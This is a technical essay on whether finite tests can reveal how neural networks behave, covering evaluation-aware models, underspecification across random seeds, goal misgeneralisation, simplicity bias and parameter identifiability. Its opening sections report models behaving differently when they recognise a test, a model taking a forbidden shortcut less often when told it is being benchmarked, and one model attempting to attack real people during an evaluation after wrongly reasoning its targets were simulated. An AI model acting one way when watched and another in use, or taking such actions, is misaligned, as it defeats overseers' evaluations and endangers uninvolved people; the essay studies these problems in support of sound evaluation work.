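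A system's behaviour can differ between tests and use only to the extent that its inputs reveal which setting it is in. Suppose that test and use are equally likely, and that the best possible guess from everything the system receives identifies the setting with probability a. Suppose also that the system takes some action with probability q₁ in tests and q₂ in use. Guessing "test" when the action occurs and "use" when it doesn't is right with probability ½ + (q₁ − q₂)/2. The action depends on the setting only through what the system receives, so this probability can't exceed a, and q₁ − q₂ is at most 2a − 1. Swapping the two guesses gives the same limit for q₂ − q₁.

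If the setting can be guessed with 55 per cent accuracy, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and use. At 50 per cent accuracy there can be no difference, and at 100 per cent there is no limit. Santos-Grueiro's own version uses the mutual information I, which measures how much the signal and the setting reveal about each other. It limits the difference to √(2I) when I is in natural units. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried to train models to rely less on such signals. This reduced the unwanted behaviour but did not guarantee its removal.

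### How well models recognise tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news site's account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test whether it was being evaluated.

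That figure shows how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, while the limit of 2a − 1 depends on how well it could tell a test from real use. If a model raised the possibility equally often in real use, doing so would not help it tell the two apart. The tendency and the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment can be studied separately, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyses both in four models.

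Models also misjudge whether a situation is real, sometimes with serious consequences. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, with invalid justifications. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real.

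Recognising an evaluation may not change a model's behaviour, and if it does, the change could be in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The models had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the success rate in opposite directions.

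A small experiment on a newer model found a stronger effect. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about a bare statement that a test is under way.

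Some evaluators already limit their conclusions for this reason. AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but it declined to conclude that models would never do so in real use. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no extreme misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. This account of Apollo's work comes from Anthropic's published test report, as quoted by Ivanov on LessWrong.

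### When the candidates are limited

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies only if the candidates include a matching pair. If the tester knows enough about the system to exclude every such pair, a finite test can be conclusive. Santos-Grueiro concedes that restricting the candidates, for example to linear policies or policies without memory, could make identification possible.

If a function is known to be a parity function of fifty variables, its outputs on 55 random inputs will probably determine its outputs on the remaining inputs, of which there are more than a quadrillion. A wrong parity function matches the correct output on each random input with probability ½, so the chance that any wrong function among the 2^50 candidates matches all 55 outputs is below 2^(−5), or about 3 per cent.

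For polynomials, the test can show with certainty that two functions are the same. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 different points, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least d + 1 zeros. Such a polynomial must be zero everywhere, so the two are the same function.

After d points, the value at any other point could still be anything, but one more point determines all the remaining values. Srivastava uses this property to scatter the trigger inputs. A random polynomial with m coefficients takes independent values at any m inputs, so earlier answers don't help the tester predict the next one.

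Whether a finite sample determines a polynomial's outputs at untested inputs depends on the assumed limit on its degree. Outputs of 0, 1 and 4 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2 identify x² if the degree is at most 2. If the degree may be 3, then x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) also fits for every number c, and its value at 3 is 9 + 6c, which can be any number. A fourth point can refute the assumption that the degree is at most 2, but no finite number of points can confirm it.

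In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied systems with memory. A *sequential machine* has a finite number of internal states. Each state has a fixed output, and each input moves the machine to a next state that depends on the current one. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment, some machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. He also showed that if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, and every state can be reached from every other, a finite experiment can identify the machine's behaviour.

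A machine with one button and one lamp illustrates both results. Suppose it has at most ten states, and the lamp is off at the start and after each of nine presses. By the tenth press the machine must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it can only repeat the same states. The ten observations therefore cover every state it will reach, so the lamp will never light. If the machine may have eleven states, the same observations are also consistent with a lamp that lights on the tenth press.

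With more than one kind of input, a similar argument works for two machines that have at most n states each and known starting states. We group all the states, at most 2n, by their outputs, then repeatedly split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input. If one round produces no split, no later round will. If the machines behave differently, we start with at least two groups and can never have more than 2n, so the splitting ends within 2n − 2 rounds. Any difference in behaviour must therefore appear within 2n − 2 inputs.

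A tester who can restart the machine could try every sequence of that length. With two kinds of input, there are 2^18, or 262,144, sequences for a machine with ten states and about 3 × 10^29 for one with fifty. A neural network running on a computer also has finitely many states, so the theorem applies to it in principle. But just 1,000 bits of memory allow 2^1000 states, and the experiment would never finish.

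A limit on the number of parameters might seem more useful, since developers know it exactly. For polynomials it is enough, because a polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and d + 1 points determine them. For ReLU networks it isn't. Three hidden units can compute

c·[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − h) + ReLU(x − a − 2h)],

which is zero everywhere except for a spike of height c·h between a and a + 2h. For any finite list of test inputs, we can make the spike narrow enough to fit between two neighbouring ones. A network with about ten parameters can thus match the constant function 0 on every tested input and differ from it by any amount somewhere else. Random sampling still limits how much of the test distribution the spike can occupy, but no finite list of inputs can certify that there is no spike.

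A limit on how steeply the outputs can change would exclude tall, narrow spikes between tested inputs. Suppose two networks that take a single number as input agree at test points spaced s apart, and the difference between their outputs changes by at most K per unit of input. Between the test points, their outputs can differ by at most Ks/2. With K = 10 and 1,001 evenly spaced tests from 0 to 1, the maximum difference is 0.005. With a hundred input numbers, testing every combination of even ten values for each would require 10^100 tests. Testers of large networks therefore need some other reason to exclude candidates that match the test results, such as evidence that training rarely produces them or measurements of the network's interior.

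## Trained networks with equal scores and different behaviour

The narrow spike shows that a network can pass any finite test and still go wrong on other inputs. If training never produced such networks, testers could mostly ignore them. To find out what training produces, researchers train the same design on the same data many times and change only the random choices, such as some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the *random seed* usually fixes these choices. They then compare the finished networks on ordinary test data and on inputs of a different kind.

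### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* Google's language model BERT 100 times. Each time, they took the released weights and trained them further to classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's activations into an answer.

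McCoy and his co-authors first tested the models on 9,815 new examples from MNLI, the collection that supplied the training data. They then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
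|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| of these: sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| of these: passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS, so even the better runs had learned sentence structure only partially, and all 100 failed on passives. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did well on the word-overlap examples and those that did badly lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space.

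The models had nearly equal scores on MNLI, but pairs of them disagreed on average on 6.9 per cent of the sample, or about 680 examples. A tester who kept the raw outputs would know that the models were different functions. But two models with 84 per cent accuracy can disagree on up to 32 per cent of examples, so these were much more alike than their scores required. The tester also couldn't work out from a few hundred scattered disagreements which model fails on swapped sentences.

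Some of the small spread in ordinary scores may also be noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the same size of BERT 1,000 times on another task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution. For a larger BERT, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

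### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem across many applications. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.7 with D = 2 fits as well as β = 0.25 with D = 20. But the first epidemic peaks with about 5 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48 per cent.

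We can't write down the equally good solutions for a large neural network in this way, so D'Amour and his co-authors retrained each network with different seeds, checked that the ordinary scores were close, and applied *stress tests*, which probe some property that matters in use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary images with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images and on 51 per cent of photographs that showed familiar objects in unusual settings. For a larger classifier, pre-trained on far more images, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 on low-contrast ones. For both designs, a copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images.

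Researchers fine-tuned five separately pre-trained BERT language models 20 times each to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But the models also tended to associate occupations with men or women, and the correlation between these associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

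The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten classifiers of retinal photographs differed more from one another on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The team also tested ten classifiers of skin conditions on four skin types and found variation beyond sampling noise in one (p = 0.03). Four comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

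Comparing runs with different seeds can reveal only the errors on which they differ. It misses an error that every run learns, which can happen when the training data reward the wrong feature. D'Amour et al. call this a *structural* failure and distinguish it from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

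In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward.

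The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. The behaviour was consistent across seeds, so agreement among ten trained agents would not have been evidence that they had learned the intended goal.

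The coin did have some influence, since the agents missed it less often than the team calculated they would if it were invisible. "Go to the right" is also only one description of what the agents learned, and "go to the wall at the end" fits the training levels just as well. The team tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, which supports "go to the right". A behavioural test can therefore distinguish between two goals once someone has thought of both.

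Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failures. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. The paper instead proposes minimising the worst expected shortfall from the best possible reward. This is provably robust in theory, but current versions of the method still sometimes fail.

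### Newer models

Later experiments found the same split between runs in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds for each configuration. The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. On sentences where the rules give different answers, the models' scores formed two clusters, so the seed could determine which rule a model followed.

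*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 transformers on sequences of brackets. A transformer could succeed in training by checking either that the brackets nest properly or that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On sequences where the two rules give different answers, 66 of the transformers (24 per cent) always followed the counting rule, and 61 of these had only one layer. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, substantially affected which rule a transformer used, while its width had no significant effect. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently followed the nesting rule when they learned the training task almost perfectly.

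Larger models trained on natural text seem to diverge less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. After an early period of agreement, the models diverged sharply. The larger ones then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, which are also less likely to appear in a test sample.

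*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found that results were mostly stable between seeds across 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst of three seeds was 0.02, and the gap exceeded 0.16 in only a tenth of cases. However, if a quarter of runs learned a different rule, a sample of three would miss them all 42 per cent of the time.

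*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed when fine-tuning a language model moved its benchmark score about twice as much as expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. Because the scores differed, this result is more about how reliable they are than about differences they hide.

These studies don't show how often the largest commercial models diverge. Repeating a full pre-training run is expensive, and even *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released 45 new runs for studying the effect of seeds, stopped at 410 million parameters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained where two goals are indistinguishable may pursue the wrong one elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

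### Why random parameters favour simple functions

The main counterargument is that training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. The favoured functions correspond to far more parameter settings, and they tend to be simple.

Even in a single unit, some functions have many more parameter settings than others. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 always give "false" and 4 always give "true". Another 11 functions have one setting each, and the remaining 3 of the 16 possible functions, including "exactly one input is 1", have none. A setting chosen at random therefore gives a constant function 59 per cent of the time.

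Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured these frequencies in a network with seven true-or-false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one true-or-false output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew the parameters at random, up to 10 billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r).

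Extended to all the functions, this law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can directly measure only about ten of them, so the rest is extrapolation. The common functions were all simple in the sense that their strings of answers compress well. This agrees with a general bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity in bits, and a and b are constants for the network design. The theory behind the bound doesn't prove that any preference exists. It implies only that if there is one, it will favour simple functions. For a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, the researchers had to calculate the probabilities by approximation, and they again found that simpler labellings were more probable.

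The preference may exist without explaining why trained networks predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing its strength. They used ten-layer networks with seven true-or-false inputs and a nonlinear function called tanh. In these networks, a wider spread of random weights weakens the preference, which they measured with 100 million random draws. They then trained networks from 1,000 starting points on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64.

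About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than guessing. On simple targets, the networks with the strong preference did much better than guessing and clearly better than the networks with the weak preference. Both did badly on very complex targets. The team found similar effects on two standard image datasets, although it could not calculate all the quantities for them.

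### What the preference implies about a fitted network

If two functions both fit the training data perfectly, their relative probability depends only on how often training favours each. Suppose this probability is proportional to 2^(−K), as Mingard and his co-authors found for the strong preference. A function ten bits simpler than a particular alternative is then 1,024 times as probable. This is a good reason to doubt that a trained network contains a particular elaborate exception, such as a tall spike at an arbitrary place.

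There are about 1,024 times as many functions at the higher level of complexity, but each is less probable by about the same factor. Each level therefore has roughly the same total probability before training, and the team's measurements show this. When the preference for simple functions is weaker, complex functions are more probable in total because there are so many more of them. With the widest spread of weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, yet random draws mostly gave complex ones. So an argument that "training prefers simple functions" depends on how strong the preference is.

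These frequencies also come from random draws, whereas real training uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the error. Valle Pérez and his co-authors had to assume that training is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data perfectly. Mingard and his co-authors found a close match between random draws and gradient descent in their small networks, but *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found a large gap in other networks.

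Pakman's team studied image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random setting of the weights that fitted all 30 classified 28.5 per cent of new images correctly, while weights found by gradient descent classified 58.7 per cent correctly. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap generally shrank with more data, which may explain why earlier studies of small and large training sets had reached opposite conclusions.

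*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that typical weights that fit the training data generalise well in networks that are deep relative to their width, but not in networks that are wide relative to their depth. Gradient descent therefore favours some fitting weights over others. This may make training even less arbitrary, but it also means that we can't infer the probabilities of different outcomes in trained networks directly from randomly drawn weights.

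### When the simplest fit is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity might favour the wrong function, even if we knew that preference exactly. In CoinRun, moving right is probably easier to learn than finding the coin, and Langosco and his co-authors expect such substitute goals to be common for this reason. Comparing the words in two sentences is also simpler than working out who did what to whom. In the networks with a strong preference for simplicity, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target.

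*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on superficial features of the training data. As a check, the paper proposes training a small network on the same data. If the small network succeeds at a task that should be difficult, the data probably contain a shortcut.

Which rule is simplest for a network also depends on its architecture. In the bracket experiment, LSTMs learned a nesting rule while many one-layer transformers learned a counting rule, although both had learned the training task almost perfectly. The rule with the shortest description may not be the simplest one for a given network.

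### From a preference to a guarantee

A preference can support a guarantee if someone has measured it. Valle Pérez and his co-authors use a theorem in which U is the set of functions that fit all m training examples and P(U) is the chance that random parameters produce one of them. If training picks among these functions in proportion to their probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the average error ε on new inputs satisfies

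−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

If P(U) is 10^−100, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the average error is at most 2.4 per cent. This holds even for a network with a billion parameters, for which counting the possible settings gave no useful limit.

The theorem depends on the assumption about training that Pakman's experiments cast doubt on. It also covers only inputs from the training distribution, so it would not have limited the errors on HANS or on levels with moved coins. P(U) is hard to measure. Estimating how the fitting weights were distributed in Pakman's experiments took up to 645 hours for a network with about 152,000 weights. Scherlis and Belrose are developing ways to estimate such probabilities for individual trained networks (*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025).

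Developers could instead measure the preference by repeating the training. If none of 100 independent runs shows a certain fault, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the pipeline produces it in at most 3 per cent of runs. This bound applies to the pipeline and doesn't certify the finished network. If the true rate is 3 per cent, a developer who always asserts that the finished network is sound will be wrong in only 3 per cent of runs, but will be wrong about every network that has the fault. That may still be good enough for some decisions, provided the developer states the rate and how it was measured. A developer who knows only that training tends to favour simple functions can't give such a rate.

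Counting faults across runs also requires a test that reveals them, and a developer who has such a test can apply it to the finished network. Knowledge of the preference would be most useful for faults that nobody has thought to test, and those are the hardest to count. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to address this problem by predicting how agents will behave in unfamiliar environments from the way they were trained. It tests agents from each of more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 environments outside the training distribution. Such predictions could supply the missing fault rates if they also hold for kinds of environment that were not used to develop them.

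## How far a network's complete function determines its parameters

Suppose a tester knew a network's output on every possible input. This would separate A from C and expose any hidden spike, but it still wouldn't separate A from B. The remaining question is how much two networks with the same function can differ. If the network's design is known, its parameters fix its hidden activations on every input, so a function that determined the parameters would also determine the internal representation. How nearly the function determines the parameters depends mainly on the network's nonlinear rule and its number of layers.

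### Networks with tanh units

Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), we can flip the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing the network's output. We can also reorder the units in a layer, as long as each keeps its own weights and bias. A layer of ten units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent parameter settings. Their hidden activations differ only in order and sign.

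Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, proved that tanh networks have no other symmetries if they meet two conditions:

- **Non-degeneracy:** every hidden unit leads, directly or through other units, to an output.
- **Irreducibility:** no two units that receive the same inputs have identical incoming weights and biases, or exactly opposite ones.

Among such networks, the complete function determines even the number of layers and the pattern of connections. Charles Fefferman had proved a similar result in 1994, but only for networks with every possible connection between neighbouring layers and no biases equal to zero.

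A network with one input and one hidden layer shows why this works. If we extend tanh to complex numbers, it becomes infinite at certain points, called poles. The unit tanh(ωt + θ) has its nearest poles directly above and below the point −θ/ω on the real line, at a distance of π/(2|ω|). Their position gives ω and θ, up to a common sign. Several units may have poles above the same point, but the one with the largest |ω| has a pole closer to the line than the others. Only a unit with the same or opposite weight and bias could cancel that pole, and irreducibility excludes such units. We can then subtract the identified unit and look for the next.

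We can't tell from the function whether the network meets the conditions. We can replace a tanh unit with an outgoing weight of 1 by two copies with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7 without changing any output. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that every network reduces to one that meets the conditions, and the function determines this reduced network. A tester could therefore certify that a tanh network has at least ten hidden units, but not that it has exactly ten.

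### Two ReLU networks that no rescaling connects

ReLU networks have more symmetries. Rescaling any ReLU unit, as we did with A's first unit, changes only the scale of its activation, but other symmetries change more than that.

Let networks D and E each have one input, two hidden ReLU units and no biases. Both have first-layer weights 1 and 2. D has output weights 1 and 1, while E has 1.5 and 0.75. Since ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), both networks compute 3·ReLU(x):

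- D: ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) = (1 + 2)·ReLU(x)
- E: 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.75·ReLU(2x) = (1.5 + 1.5)·ReLU(x)

To check whether rescaling could turn D into E, we multiply the weights along each path from input to output. Stock and Gribonval (2021) use these path products in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* because rescaling leaves them unchanged. If rescaling doubles a unit's incoming weight, it also halves the outgoing weight, so their product stays the same.

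| Network | Path through unit 1 | Path through unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 | 3 |

Rescaling D leaves its products at 1 and 2, and reordering its units can only swap them. No combination of the two can therefore turn D into E, whose products are both 1.5. Any two products that add up to 3 would give the same function, so the function determines their sum but not how the units share it. Recording the hidden layer wouldn't distinguish D from E, because they have the same first-layer weights and hence the same activations on every input.

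This freedom exists because both units bend at the same input, x = 0. If we give the second unit a bias of −1 in both networks, it bends at 0.5 instead. D's slope then rises by 1 at the first bend and by 2 at the second, while E's rises by 1.5 at each. The complete function now shows how much each unit contributes.

ReLU identities can also change the number of units. Zhang and Bölcskei use the example

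ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1,

which replaces one unit with three and a constant. The identity holds because the first two terms on the right always add up to 2x − 1.

In a network with a single hidden layer, randomly chosen weights rarely produce exact coincidences like the shared bend in D and E. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites earlier proofs that, outside such special cases, the network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

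### Bends that deeper layers hide

With two hidden layers, the parameters can remain undetermined without any coincidence. Take a network with one unit in each layer that computes

ReLU(ReLU(x + b) − 1 − b).

For every b above −1, this equals ReLU(x − 1). The first unit bends at x = −b, but the second unit is off until x exceeds 1, so the first bend never shows in the output. We can therefore move that bend by changing the two biases together, without changing the output. For the input 0, the first unit's activation is 0 if b = 0, 0.5 if b = 0.5 and 3 if b = 3. Rescaling can't explain the difference, because it can't turn 0 into 0.5. This freedom remains if the weights change slightly, because the second unit is still off where the first one bends.

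Gegenfurtner and her co-authors prove the converse for networks with two hidden layers and at least two inputs. They consider *generic* parameters, meaning those without accidental alignments or cancellations. If some second-layer unit is active anywhere along a first-layer unit's bend, every generic network of the same design with the same function must have that bend too. They use this to describe all the symmetries of generic networks in a class they call bottleneck architectures. They also construct networks that aren't identifiable even though every pair of neighbouring layers is, so checking a deep network two layers at a time can't establish that the whole network is identifiable.

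Armenta (2026) argues in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that researchers often treat hidden activations as properties of the function, although they also depend on the choice of parameters. The linear map that a ReLU network applies near a given input generally depends only on the function, but it doesn't show how the network computes the function.

### Equivalence as logical derivation

Zhang and Bölcskei characterise all the symmetries of ReLU networks by translating networks into *Łukasiewicz logic*, in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. It has three operations:

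- "not x" is 1 − x.
- x ⊕ y, a form of "or", is min(1, x + y).
- x ⊙ y, a form of "and", is max(0, x + y − 1).

One of their examples is a pair of networks with inputs from 0 to 1. The first computes ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1) and has two units in its first hidden layer. The second computes ReLU(3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 2) and has one. Both return 0 up to x = 5/6 and 6x − 5 after that. The method connects them in three steps:

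1. **Extraction.** An algorithm replaces each ReLU with units that clip their values at both 0 and 1, then writes a logical formula for each unit. Here ReLU(2x − 1) becomes x ⊙ x, and ReLU(4x − 3) becomes four copies of x joined by ⊙. Substituting these into the later units turns each network into six copies of x joined by ⊙, with the brackets in different places.
2. **Derivation.** The axioms of the logic allow us to move the brackets, which turns one formula into the other. In general, a theorem by the logician C. C. Chang guarantees that if two formulas always have the same truth value, a finite number of such steps leads from one to the other.
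3. **Reconstruction.** A single long formula no longer shows which unit computed what. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore keep each unit's formula attached to a diagram of the network, from which a second algorithm recovers the original network exactly.

The intermediate steps of a derivation need not correspond to any network. Simpler methods, which change one working network into another a layer at a time, therefore can't reach every equivalent network.

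Moving brackets can change a network's intermediate values without changing its output. The formulas x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) and (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z always give the same result. But for inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a network built like the first formula computes an intermediate value of 0.5, and one built like the second computes 0.3, though both return 0.6. For inputs between 0 and 1, B's first ReLU never clips anything, so simpler axioms connect A and B without the rule for moving brackets.

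The basic theorem covers networks with whole-number weights and biases and with inputs and outputs from 0 to 1. With extra axioms for dividing and multiplying by constants, it extends to all real weights and any bounded box of inputs. The extraction step also requires the networks to meet a non-degeneracy condition, which Zhang and Bölcskei describe as mild. Like the conditions for tanh networks, it restricts the network rather than the function, so a tester who has only outputs must assume it holds.

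Within these limits, two networks have the same function exactly when a derivation connects them. A tester who knew the complete function could therefore describe every network that might have produced it, but couldn't work out which one did.

### Fixing the weights from a finite list of inputs

If the tester knows the design, some ReLU networks can be identified from much less than the complete function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which the outputs on one region of inputs determine all the weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling, and therefore the outputs everywhere else. The proof works layer by layer, using the places where the function bends to find the weights. Without such conditions, one region may not be enough. For example, A and C agree on all inputs below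 1, because the only bend that distinguishes them is at 1.

A region still contains infinitely many inputs. Stock and Gribonval gave a condition under which some finite set of inputs is enough to fix the parameters *locally*, up to rescaling. This means that any sufficiently close setting with the same outputs on the set must be a rescaled version of the original. They proved that such a set exists but didn't provide a way to check a particular one. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, supplied a check:

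1. For each hidden unit, hold the largest outgoing weight constant. This removes the freedom to rescale.
2. Calculate how each output on the test inputs would change with a small change in each remaining parameter, and arrange the results in a table with one row per output and one column per parameter.
3. Find the table's rank, the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows. If the rank equals the number of columns, the inputs fix the parameters locally.

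The check works because a small change in the parameters almost never switches a unit on or off for any of the test inputs. While the same units stay on, the outputs depend linearly on the path products.

We can apply the check to network A, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), including a bias on the output. It has seven parameters. Holding one outgoing weight constant for each hidden unit leaves five, so the tester needs at least five outputs. The inputs −1, 0.25, 0.75, 2 and 3 are sufficient:

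- The output at −1 gives the output bias, because both hidden units are off.
- The outputs at 0.25 and 0.75 then give the first unit's weight and bias.
- The outputs at 2 and 3 give the second unit's weight and bias.

A million random inputs between 0 and 1 would not be enough, because the rank would be only 2. The second unit is off for all of them, so its columns contain only zeros. The first unit is always on, so its bias and the output bias have the same effect. A random test set can fail in the same way for a larger network if it rarely or never activates some of the units. The minimum number of inputs also grows with the network. A classifier with ten outputs and a million free parameters needs at least 100,000 inputs, however well the tester chooses them.

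Even a successful check rules out only nearby alternatives. The network

1 − ReLU(1 − x) + 2·ReLU(−0.5 − x)

has the same design as A and gives the same outputs on all five inputs. At −2, however, it returns 1 and A returns 0. The five inputs fix A's parameters locally, but they don't even determine its function.

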